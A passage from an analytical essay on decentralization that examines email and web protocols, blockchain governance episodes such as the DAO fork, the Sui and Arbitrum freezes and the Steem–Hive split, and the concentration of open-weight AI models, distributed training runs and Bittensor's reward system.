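The web is the best of these examples. Marlinspike complained that its main protocol, HTTP, had been stuck at version 1.1 since 1997. Two new versions have since come into wide use. Browser makers and large websites could adopt them together, and anyone who hadn't upgraded could still use version 1.1.

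Email has also changed. By 2025, 79.3% of the domains with MX records in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) also had an SPF record. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers is spreading through mail servers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* found it on more than 143,000 domains for sending mail and 150,000 for reading it. A single company caused most of each recent jump. The host Migadu accounted for 54% of the increase in connections between mail servers in one two-week period, and the German host Strato accounted for 97% of the net increase for sending in the next two weeks.

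A server can adopt any of these successful changes alone and fall back on the old method when the other side hasn't caught up. Email remains stuck on end-to-end encryption, which requires both correspondents to have keys and compatible programs. Marlinspike's argument therefore holds for changes that both users must make, but much less for changes that servers can make on their behalf. However, the Strato figures indicate that email can now change quickly partly because so few companies have to act.

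His argument also doesn't explain the concentration within email, though it does account for people leaving open networks for closed ones. Gmail and a server in somebody's basement use the same slow-moving protocol. Google won on storage, spam filtering and convenience, none of which required changing that protocol. Podcasting is another difficulty for his theory, because it has thrived even though its basic format has barely changed in twenty years.

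### What a standard can secure

Nottingham better explains the concentration within email. His essay, RFC 9518, appears in the series that includes internet standards, but it is his own view and not a standard. He argues that open standards may be necessary for decentralization but cannot guarantee it, because the pressures toward centralization are mostly economic and legal. Adopting a standard is also voluntary, and many of the largest XMPP services used the protocol internally but refused to connect to other services.

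"Necessary but not sufficient" is hard to refute, since it fits nearly any outcome. Nottingham's more specific claim is that decentralizing one function often moves centralization elsewhere. The evidence supports this well. Mastodon spread administration over thousands of people, who then rented hosting from a few networks. Email domains that keep their own servers often route incoming mail through a filtering company. Similarly, when Ethereum validators no longer had to build blocks themselves, three builders took over the work.

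He also defends some centralization as useful or unavoidable. Domain names need a single root directory, because otherwise example.org could lead to different places for different people. ICANN, an international body with representatives from governments, companies and users, oversees that directory. He worries most about central points that people do not consider necessary, that answer to nobody, or that favor parties who are then hard to displace. This is a sensible test, and Microsoft's internal block list looks worse under it than the domain name system, even though that system is far more centralized.

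The protocols that survived support his argument. A domain owner can move a website, podcast feed or email address to another company only because everyone consults the same directory of names. Bluesky copied this arrangement, with one directory of users and many possible hosts. In each case, a narrow central service, with rules about how it may operate, lets people change the companies that do everything else. The central service is still a point of control, and someone who loses a domain also loses any address that uses it.

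Nottingham recommends that standards make switching easy, and expects more from laws that require large services to connect with others than from voluntary adoption. Easy switching did not stop concentration from rising in email, where domain owners have always been able to change providers. In Liu and colleagues' data, most of the US government domains that left Google between late 2019 and mid-2021 seem to have gone to Microsoft.

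### What email users kept

Someone who owns a domain can leave a mail provider by opening an account elsewhere, copying over the old messages and changing the MX record. New mail soon arrives at the new provider. Friends, banks and employers keep using the same address, and most never learn of the change. The person can still write to everyone who stayed with the old provider. Users who leave Twitter, including the migrants with 38 followers, can't keep their old handle or write to the people who stayed.

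This freedom depends on owning the domain. Google owns gmail.com, so a Gmail user who leaves has to give every contact a new address and update every account that uses the old one. Rosenthal uses Gmail but downloads all his messages every month and could move them to a mail server he already runs. He describes himself as part of a very select minority.

Marlinspike argued that closed chat apps had become easier to leave than an email provider. These apps identify people by phone number, so a new app can find a user's friends in the phone's address book. This is a reasonable point about someone with a Gmail address, who can't take it to another provider. But as the Matrix team replied, the friends still have to install the new app. People who change email providers don't need their friends to switch too.

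Mastodon users have some of the portability that email users have. They can move to another instance and bring their followers, but not their old posts. If their old instance has already shut down, they have to start over. Bluesky and Nostr separate a user's identity from the host, which is closer to owning a domain.

Someone who owns a domain can move to a small email server and keep their address, but large providers such as Google and Microsoft still filter mail from that server and decide whether to deliver it to their users.

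## Cases in which control was used, seized or resisted

People who fork a blockchain can take the whole ledger, including every balance, whereas someone who leaves an email provider can take at most an address and old messages. If a chain's most powerful participants know that others can leave this way, they may have less control than one would expect from their shares.

### Ethereum reverses the DAO theft

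The first large DAO, called The DAO, was an investment fund run by code on Ethereum. In spring 2016 it collected about $150 million, roughly 14% of all ether. Its code paid out withdrawals before updating balances, and on 17 June an attacker exploited this bug to withdraw the same money repeatedly. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) puts the theft at 3.6 million ether, worth $50–60 million, and reports that ether's price fell from $21.50 to $15 within hours.

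The DAO's own rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether for about a month. Developers first proposed that miners refuse any transaction that touched it. They dropped the idea when researchers showed that anyone could then swamp miners with transactions that took work to check and paid no fee. The alternative was a hard fork, a change of rules that older software doesn't accept. The fork would move the DAO's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it, and leave all other transactions unchanged.

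In an informal poll weighted by ether, 87% of the vote favored the fork, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took part. Geth's developers made support for the fork the default setting in their program, the leading one for Ethereum. Most miners switched to the new chain on 20 July, which let the investors reclaim their ether. A minority continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the stolen funds.

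Five weeks of public argument made the process fairly open for an emergency, but a small number of developers wrote the remedy and chose the default. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) takes the episode as proof that a ledger can be altered once enough is at stake.

### Sui's validators freeze stolen funds

On 22 May 2025 attackers took about $223 million from Cetus, a token exchange on the Sui blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that they had moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators began refusing transactions from the two addresses that held the rest. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with two thirds of the stake, so validators with slightly more than a third can block it. Sui's validators did not hold a vote before the freeze.

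Sui's validators voted on whether to take back the stolen $162 million. The Sui Foundation, which organized the vote, left out its own stake. Ordinary holders could influence the result only by moving their stake to a validator they agreed with. Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote closed after two days instead of the planned seven. A software upgrade then let a chosen address send only two transactions as if it were the thief. The money went to an account with six keys, two each for Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec. Any four keys could move it, so two of the three organizations were enough, although the foundation promised to sign only if the others could not.

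Jakobson, in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, compared the vote to the DAO fork. Ethereum took five weeks to act, while Sui's validators stopped the thief the same day and settled the matter within a week, and no breakaway chain followed.

Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains that found 16 able to freeze funds and another 19 that could add this ability with small changes. They also count 601 exploits since 2016 that emergency powers might have contained. Such powers were used in 130 of them, which account for 22% of the cases but 78% of the losses, so people seem to use them mainly when a lot of money is at stake. In the 52 best-documented cases, small groups of keyholders typically needed about 30 minutes to contain the damage, while votes took days or weeks.

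### Freezes and rollbacks in 2026

In April 2026, thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a staking service, and moved part of it to Arbitrum, a chain built on Ethereum. Any nine members of Arbitrum's twelve-member security council can replace the chain's core contracts. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly installed a contract that could send instructions in another account's name, used it to move 30,766 ether out of the thieves' account, and then restored the original contract. People on Arbitrum's forum mostly approved, but one pointed out that the same method would work against anybody.

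Arbitrum's token holders voted by 90.96% to release the ether, worth about $70 million, to a fund for the victims (The Block, *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, 2026). By then, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had also claimed it, arguing that North Korean hackers were behind the theft. The Defiant reports that a judge let the vote proceed without deciding whether these creditors could have the money. Before the freeze, only the thief could move the ether, so a court order would have achieved little. Once the council showed that it could move the ether, courts and creditors had somebody to make demands on, however honest the council's members were.

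The validators of Cronos, a chain backed by the exchange Crypto.com, went further and discarded the chain's last 10,961 blocks, almost two hours of history. On 30 August an attacker had driven up the price of a little-traded token about a hundredfold and borrowed $120.4 million against it. The rollback recovered $111.2 million but also cancelled every unrelated payment made in that time (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). A seller who had just shipped something would have lost both the goods and the money. Harmony, another chain, announced plans for a similar rollback the same month after someone forged trillions of its tokens (Faridi, 2026, *Harmony Protocol Plans Network Rollback After Token Forgery Exploit*). Polygon Labs has scheduled a narrower change for 10 December, which would recover tokens from five blocked addresses (EconoTimes,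 2026, *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout*).

Daodu argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum are safe from this because thousands of independent miners or validators could never coordinate it. That is doubtful for Bitcoin, where a few pool managers choose the contents of most blocks. In March 2013 a software fault split Bitcoin in two, and developers persuaded one large pool, BTC Guild, to abandon the longer branch, which erased 24 blocks. Self-interest is probably a better protection than the number of miners. Binance considered asking miners to undo the theft of 7,000 bitcoin in May 2019, but dropped the idea within a day because it would damage trust in Bitcoin.

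### Steem and the move to Hive

Steem is a blockchain that pays people in tokens for blog posts. Its token holders elect 20 witnesses, who produce the blocks and decide on upgrades. A holder can vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carries the holder's full voting weight, so one bloc with slightly more stake than any other can fill all 20 seats. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that the witnesses seldom changed and suggested that a few large holders may control the seats.

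In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steemit owned roughly a fifth of all Steem tokens and had promised not to vote with them. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) records that Steem's elected witnesses froze the tokens because they did not trust Sun to keep that promise. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked customers' tokens and voted for Sun's candidates, who took all 20 witness seats and lifted the freeze.

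Customers had not agreed to this, and staking tied up their money. Steem returned staked tokens in 13 weekly installments, according to *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020). Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days, saying they had thought they were supporting a routine upgrade. The old witnesses won some seats back, but neither side had enough seats to change the rules.

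On 20 March Steem's former witnesses and developers launched Hive, a copy of Steem. They kept the same posts, followers and balances, but left out the tokens Sun had bought and those of some accounts that had supported him. Two months later, Steem's witnesses took 23.6 million tokens, worth about $5 million, from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had backed Hive.

Hive is the best example of users escaping a takeover. Writers kept their archives and readers, large exchanges listed the new token within weeks, and it has usually traded above Steem's since. But Sun kept control of Steem, and people who stayed had to accept his witnesses. Those who left were also relying on another small group, Hive's founders, who decided for themselves whose balances to leave out.

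### Votes borrowed for a few seconds

Beanstalk, a project on Ethereum that issued a dollar-linked token, gave votes to people who deposited money. An emergency proposal could take effect after one day if it had two thirds of the votes. On 16 April 2022 an attacker proposed handing over the project's deposits, and a day later carried out the following steps in a single transaction:

1. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans. These need no collateral because the whole transaction fails unless the borrower repays within it.
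2. The attacker deposited the money in Beanstalk, which gave the attacker more than two thirds of the votes.
3. The attacker approved the proposal and received the deposits.
4. The attacker repaid the loans and kept about $76 million.

The project lost about $182 million in all. Its developers shut it down and restarted it in August, replacing automatic votes with a group of trusted keyholders, so the attack left fewer people in control.

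Many DAOs use lock-ups against vote buying. A lock-up would have defeated this attack, since a flash loan can't last a week. Lock-ups did not help at Steem, where the exchanges accepted a 13-week lock because the tokens belonged to their customers.

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys attacked Compound by buying enough tokens to win a vote. Their proposal, which passed by 682,191 to 633,636, was to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a vault that the group ran. The group gave up the money within days in return for a promise to work on paying rewards to token holders. The holders of most of Compound's tokens had not voted, and they could have defeated the proposal by voting against it.

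An attacker took over Tornado Cash's DAO in May 2023, drained about $1 million and then offered to give control back, which Fortune (2023) describes as rare but not unheard of. The attacker couldn't touch users' deposits, because nobody can change the contracts that hold them. Removing a power altogether protected users better than spreading it among voters, but it also rules out repairs. When an attacker found a flaw in Balancer in November 2025, its team could pause the newer pools. It could not pause the older ones, because its emergency powers over them had expired (Elem and Talmon).

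### Miners leave GHash.io

GHash.io was a mining pool that charged no fees and grew quickly. In January 2014 it had about 42% of Bitcoin's computing power. After public alarm it promised to avoid a majority, and some miners left. By June it had grown again and passed 50% for several hours. More miners left, and in July the pool promised to stay below 40%. A year later it was a minor pool, and it closed in 2016.

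Miners could leave within minutes at almost no cost, and enough of them did. The pool's managers also had reason to cooperate, since an attack would have lowered the value of the bitcoin they were earning. But the January promise lasted only five months, and the later decline was partly for business reasons. The pool's owner suspended its rented-mining service in January 2015 because low prices had made it unprofitable.

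The miners also needed to know how large the pool was. GHash.io put its own name on its blocks, so anyone could see its share rising. In 2024, AntPool and its apparent partners had nearly as large a share as GHash.io had in January 2014, but they operated under several names, and no comparable exodus of miners followed.

### The block size dispute

Bitcoin's blocks could hold one megabyte of transactions, enough for only a few payments per second. People argued for years about raising the limit. Larger blocks would make payments cheaper, but they would also make it harder for ordinary people to run a node that checks the whole chain.

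In May 2017, 58 companies signed an agreement in New York to activate SegWit, an upgrade that fits somewhat more transactions into each block, and then to double the block size limit within six months. The signers included large exchanges, wallet companies, and mining pools with more than 80% of Bitcoin's computing power. Most developers of Bitcoin Core, the program that nearly all nodes ran, opposed the doubling.

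Miners cannot raise the limit alone. Each node checks every block and rejects any that is too large, however much computing power went into it. Some users used this to put pressure on the miners, announcing that from 1 August their nodes would also reject blocks that did not signal support for SegWit. The miners adopted SegWit just before the deadline. People still dispute whether the users' threat or the New York agreement was responsible, and the timing is consistent with both. On 1 August, supporters of much larger blocks left and launched Bitcoin Cash.

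The doubling was due in mid-November. Traders were already trading claims on the coins that a split would create, and priced the New York version at a small fraction of the existing one. On 8 November the plan's leaders called it off, writing that they had not built enough agreement.

This is strong evidence against judging control by mining shares alone. Effective control, as defined for d/acc's assumption, includes deciding next year's rules, and companies with most of the mining power couldn't do that. However, the result shows only that many people could block a change, which takes much less coordination than passing one. The miners could still have delayed payments. The winning side also depended on the few developers who maintained Bitcoin Core, and on exchanges, which would have decided which coin to call bitcoin.

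### What a fork leaves behind

These cases are the best counterargument to the concentration figures in earlier sections. If users can easily leave or start a fork, and take their assets and data with them, a pool with a 40% share or a voter with a majority has power only as long as users tolerate it. GHash.io and the New York agreement fit this well. Later forks show that this limit on their power depends on what users can take when they leave.

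| Breakaway chain | Started | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | July 2016 | Its coin was worth about 1% of an ether or less in 2025 |
| Bitcoin Cash | August 2017 | Its coin was worth less than 1% of a bitcoin in 2025 |
| Hive | March 2020 | Its token has usually been worth more than Steem's |
| BIP-110 chain | August 2026 | It stopped after two blocks |

Prices are only a rough measure of how many people followed, because one rich holder can affect a price more than thousands of small ones. But the differences are too large to be an accident. Most of Steem's active developers moved to Hive. In the other cases, the main developers, exchanges and businesses stayed where they were and kept the familiar name.

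BIP-110 was a proposal to restrict how much non-payment data people could store on Bitcoin. Its supporters tried to repeat the users' success of 2017 by rejecting blocks that did not signal support. In 2017, though, miners had already agreed to adopt SegWit. *Bitcoin’s BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (The Block, 2026) describes their support for BIP-110 as negligible. *BIP-110 monitoring stream* (0xB10C) recorded that the main chain had already gained seven blocks when the breakaway chain gained its second. One supporter pointed to an estimated 18,000 nodes on his side. The developer Murch (2026) replied that the only miner producing blocks on the breakaway chain had given up and that the network had clearly rejected the change.

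A Bitcoin fork can copy the ledger but not the computing power. If 1% of that power moves to the fork, a block takes about 17 hours, and the next adjustment of mining difficulty can be nearly four years away. Bitcoin Cash avoided this by adding a rule that lowered the difficulty sooner. A chain with little computing power is also easy to attack, and attackers rewrote parts of Ethereum Classic's transaction history in 2019 and 2020.

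Stablecoins are an even bigger obstacle to leaving by fork. A fork duplicates every USDC entry in the ledger, but Circle still has only one dollar for each pair. When some miners planned to keep a mined version of Ethereum running after its 2022 switch to staking, Circle and Tether announced that they would honor their tokens only on the staking chain. The copied tokens were worthless, and lending programs that relied on them could not work properly. In 2016, little on Ethereum depended on an outside company's promise. Leaving has therefore become harder as Ethereum has grown, and d/acc's assumption is about large, established systems like this one.

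Customers who keep their coins on an exchange can't decide to join a fork. Coinbase's customers waited until December 2017 for the Bitcoin Cash that other holders had received in August.

The rules of Nouns, the small DAO that auctions its tokens, let dissatisfied members split off with their share of the treasury if holders of 20% of the tokens join them. In September 2023, holders of 56% left with about $27 million. Many were traders who had bought tokens for less than each token's share of the treasury. The right to leave protected dissatisfied members, but it also let outsiders profit from helping to break up the organization.

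### Whether the threat has to be used

Even where some people can leave easily, their leaving may not restrain whoever is in charge. Suppose a company has 100 customers who each pay $10 and cost nothing to serve. If it raises the price to $12, it earns less than before only if at least 17 of them leave. Losing a few experts who can run their own servers will not change its decision, however good their alternatives are. The threat to leave has to come from people who together matter to the company, as GHash.io's miners did to their pool.

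It helps if people occasionally carry out the threat to leave, because this shows that leaving works and keeps the necessary tools and skills in use. Hive is a reason for any future buyer of a social blockchain to hesitate. But a failed attempt probably weakens the threat, and miners now have less to fear from another campaign like BIP-110. A threat can also work without being carried out. Binance dropped its 2019 plan before anybody left Bitcoin, although it is hard to know how much the prospect of a split mattered.

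### What the famous cases leave out

These cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often people use or abuse control. Researchers' success rates have a similar weakness. Elem and Talmon find that votes contained or recovered from an attack with 87.8% success, compared with 38.0% for small groups of keyholders. But the figure for votes comes from five cases, and in some of them somebody else had already frozen the money.

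Many uses of power attract little attention. In an interview for *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025), one node operator described taking back free tokens that nobody had claimed and reinstating validators whom the protocol had banned for life. The operator disapproved of such changes but said that after a majority vote "basically everybody has to follow suit". Those decisions were at least put to a public vote, but other uses of power are harder to trace. If a pool manager leaves a payment out of a few blocks, the ledger shows when the payment finally arrived but not why it was late. A proposal that somebody never made because the largest voter would have opposed it leaves no record.

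Successful deterrence is as hard to observe as quiet abuse. Some pool managers and large token holders may have considered abusing their position and decided against it because they expected users to leave. Missing these cases makes the systems look worse than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of missing quiet abuse. Nobody has a good estimate of how many cases of either kind there are.

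## Decentralized AI so far: open weights, shared training and token networks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters. A downloaded copy works the same however many other people use the model, whereas people who fork a blockchain need miners, exchanges and stablecoin issuers to follow them. The copy also keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or regrets the release.

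Getting a copy of a model is much easier than training the next one, though. Training a strong model takes thousands of chips, and few organizations have that many. Some projects try to spread training across machines connected over the internet. Token networks such as Bittensor try to pay people for taking part.

### Who makes the models people download

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than two million of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analyzes the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face and had access to better logs than outsiders have. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most purposes, they also counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really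 uses.

Concentration among developers fell steeply and then began to rise. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40–60% of downloads. The release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then led thousands of hobbyists to publish their own adaptations, and the share of downloads held by developers outside the top 20 grew from a fifth to more than half. Concentration rose in 2025, mainly because of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, which together had 14% of downloads of recent models. China's total of 17.1% passed the United States' 15.8%.

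The rise started from a low level. The shares of the ten leading developers in the year to August 2025 imply an HHI of about 0.05, which is what roughly 20 developers with equal shares would produce and is lower than the figure for email providers. The most downloaded developer, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% and mostly repackages other people's models so that they run on ordinary computers. When Longpre and colleagues also credited adapted models to whoever made the original, developers outside the top 20 still had more than half of downloads. Without that check, repackaging could have hidden a much more concentrated group of original developers, as several mining pools' names hid one block template.

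But download counts are a poor guide to who can make the strongest models, because most downloads are of small models. The mean size of a downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. At 16 bits per parameter, the 2025 median model takes up 0.8 gigabytes and fits on a phone.

Kimi K2, a Chinese model popular in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes, which takes thirteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to store them. Halving the precision reduces this to seven. The model uses only 32 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one), which saves computation, but the rest have to stay available because the next token may need different ones. So in practice, only companies, universities and people willing to rent machines from them can run the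 model. That is still thousands of independent parties, many more than choose the contents of Bitcoin's blocks.

### A copy nobody can recall

If DeepSeek stopped publishing models, every existing copy would still run, and a government that wanted to recall them would have to find every one. Control over models already released is therefore about as widely spread as d/acc's supporters could want.

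The supply of new models is much more fragile. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from a handful of Chinese companies and trail the best closed models by months. Any of these companies could stop releasing them if its investors want more revenue or its government objects. If the gap were six months and all of them stopped on the same day, the gap a year later would be 18 months, assuming closed models kept improving at the same pace. Old models would be fine for many purposes, but less so for cyber defense, where attackers may have new ones.

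Other developers could keep adapting the old models, but most could not rebuild them without the training data. Models whose developers disclosed and shared that data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Without the data, people also can't check what went into a model. Developers increasingly require people to accept conditions before downloading, as Meta does with its Llama models, though this doesn't affect copies that people already have.

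Open models remained available even as Google, Meta and OpenAI went from dominating downloads to a marginal share, because other developers took over. This is somewhat reassuring, but most of these developers were adapting models that someone else had paid to train, and only a few had the money to replace a leading developer.

People also don't necessarily use open models just because they can. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, although open ones cost about a sixth as much to deploy. Similarly, almost none of Bluesky's users have moved to another host, though they are able to.

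### How machines train a model over the internet

A model learns by processing a batch of text and working out a small correction to every parameter. When several machines share the work, they have to combine their corrections before starting the next batch. Inside a data center, they do this over very fast cables. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over ordinary home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

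The remedy is to exchange corrections less often and to send much less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that worked roughly like this:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps.
2. The participant adds up how much each parameter has changed, and divides the changes into blocks of 4,096.
3. From each block the participant keeps only the 64 largest changes and rounds them to 2 bits each. Whatever is left out goes into a buffer that carries over to the next round.
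4. Everyone uploads the result, downloads the others' and applies the average, so that all start the next round with the same model again.

Each of the 64 changes needs 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. A block therefore takes 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 changes at the usual 32 bits each. Because participants exchange changes only once every 30 steps, total traffic is about 4,400 times lower than with a full exchange at every step.

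When participants train separately between exchanges of updates, learning becomes less efficient as more of them join. Epoch AI estimates that training takes 1.5 times as much computing power with eight participants, and perhaps 6 times as much with 10,000. A large enough network could supply the extra computing power.

Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds, compared with 20 minutes of training, with each participant limited to downloading 500 megabits per second. This is hard to reconcile with their compression figures, which imply that each participant uploads about 2 gigabytes for a model with 72 billion parameters. Downloading 19 of these uploads at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. Finishing in 70 seconds would require a connection of over 4 gigabits per second, which is common in data centers but rare in homes.

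### The largest runs

The table estimates the size of four runs with the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Who could join | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 29 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with suitable hardware | 48 × 10²² |
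| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone | 2.6 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these training runs, and its organizers did not choose who took part. But they expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are designed for data centers. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but each round had an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20. Twenty participants with eight chips each would have 160 in total, which would fit in one small data center.

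Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular picture of volunteers pooling their computers. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained it over 40 days, alongside a few nodes run by the organizers. Its developer, Pluralis Research, splits each model across machines so that none has to hold all of it. Covenant-72B used about 18 times as much computing power with far fewer contributors. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but organizers have an economic reason to prefer a few well-equipped contributors, since one participant with eight data-center chips is easier to coordinate than hundreds with gaming computers.

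Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. This is a good sign for the method, because Llama 2 70B is similar in size and was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. But the result only puts Covenant-72B level with a model released in 2023.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized training runs had used about a thousandth of the computing power used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was finished later, but its computing power falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those runs, so it did not close the gap. The computing power of decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that of frontier training about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

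Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough for a model of GPT-4's generation but not for a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin is a more encouraging comparison, because its miners have about $30 billion of equipment and buildings, and the same amount spent on AI would have paid for a frontier run. However, Bitcoin reached that size by paying its miners, most of whom now work through a few pools. A training network that grew the same way might become similarly concentrated.

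Frontier companies are also spreading their training across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from runs that a large cloud company divides among its own distant data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run of the second kind, spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers. Such a run is geographically decentralized, but one company can still stop it.

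### Who directs a shared run

Community training spreads the work more than the decisions. Covenant AI's team chose the model's design and training data, and changed the learning rate twice during the run, once because fewer people had taken part than expected and once because progress had stalled. A scoring program called the validator picked which contributions to use in each round. It tested whether each contribution improved the model, and whether the improvement was greater on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which helps catch people copying each other's work. Contributors were therefore in much the same position as members of a mining pool.

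Contributors could leave as easily as pool members, and they could take the model with them, because the team published the finished model and intermediate versions under a license that lets anyone reuse them. A group that disliked the team's choices could have continued training from the latest published version if it had enough chips.

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has gone back to centralized training for at least one large model, INTELLECT-3. Its second model, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 nodes to generate practice answers, from which the model then learned. INTELLECT-3 used the same kind of training on a larger scale, but in a centralized setting. Epoch AI expects that success to lead to larger decentralized runs. It may, but Prime Intellect has unusual experience with both methods, and its choice for the bigger model is at least weak evidence that centralized training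 is more practical.

### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Covenant-72B's participants earned tokens through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI services in a currency called TAO. Bittensor has subnets, each a market for one kind of work, such as generating images or training a language model, with its own rules and token. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counted 128 active subnets in March 2026, when TAO had a total market value of about $3.4 billion and the subnets' tokens were worth another $1.4 billion.

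According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, payment has two stages. The chain creates new TAO with every block and divides it among the subnets, and each subnet periodically pays out its own token. Of the payout, 41% goes to miners, who do the AI work, 41% to validators, who score it, and 18% to the subnet's owner. (Neither role has much to do with its namesake on Bitcoin or Ethereum.)

Each validator's score counts in proportion to the tokens staked with it, and a rule cuts any score down to the highest level that at least half the stake supports. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Validators with 75% of the stake gave at least 0.3, so the rule cuts the 0.8 to 0.3. The miner's final score is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.275. The rule protects a subnet against a validator with a minority of the stake that inflates a miner's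 score, but it does not limit the scores of a validator with more than half.

### How concentrated stake and rewards are

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined the 64 subnets active up to February 2025, using nearly two years of daily records from 121,567 wallets. They work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralized AI project. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

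These percentages are alarming partly because they count so many wallets. Miners do not need much stake, and some subnets had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets over the period, although a subnet in 2026 has room for only 256 participants at a time. One percent of wallets would be a large conspiracy of 200 in a subnet with 20,000 wallets, but only three in a subnet with 300. The HHI of stake among validators, whose scores decide the payments, is a better guide. Its median was 0.06, equivalent to about 17 validators with equal stakes and lower than for Bitcoin's mining pools. One owner may have several wallets, so stake may be more concentrated than this.

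Lui and Sun also found that older and larger subnets were less concentrated, with HHI leveling off near 0.08 after about six months. This is one of the few findings that support d/acc's assumption, since control seems to spread as a subnet matures. But they compared different subnets, so the older ones may be less concentrated because subnets dominated by a few people failed early.

Miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8, depending on the subnet) than with their "trust" scores (0.1 to 0.3). Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than quality. That may be right, but trust measures how far validators agree about a miner, and they can agree in rating bad work highly.

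One of their remedies is to cap how much of a wallet's stake counts. A rich holder could get around this cap by opening more wallets, the same problem Kwon and colleagues found with mining rewards.

All this describes Bittensor before 13 February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new tokens among subnets. An upgrade that day made the division depend on how much people were willing to stake on each subnet, so the concentration of stake may now be quite different.

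### Covenant AI walks out

Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, a month after publishing the largest decentralized training run. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). He accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of stopping payments to Covenant's subnets, taking away Covenant's control over its chat channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on it. The price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

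Steeves denied most of this the next day. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him writing that he had no power to suspend payments. He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sale had affected their payments just as anyone's would. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, but said Dare was removing honest criticism. He said he did not know what the infrastructure complaint meant.

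Outsiders cannot easily tell who was right about most of these points. But even if Steeves's defense is entirely true, it shows that when a subnet's income depends on the market for its token, a large holder can reduce that income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves described his sales as small, less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, but that also means he held much more.

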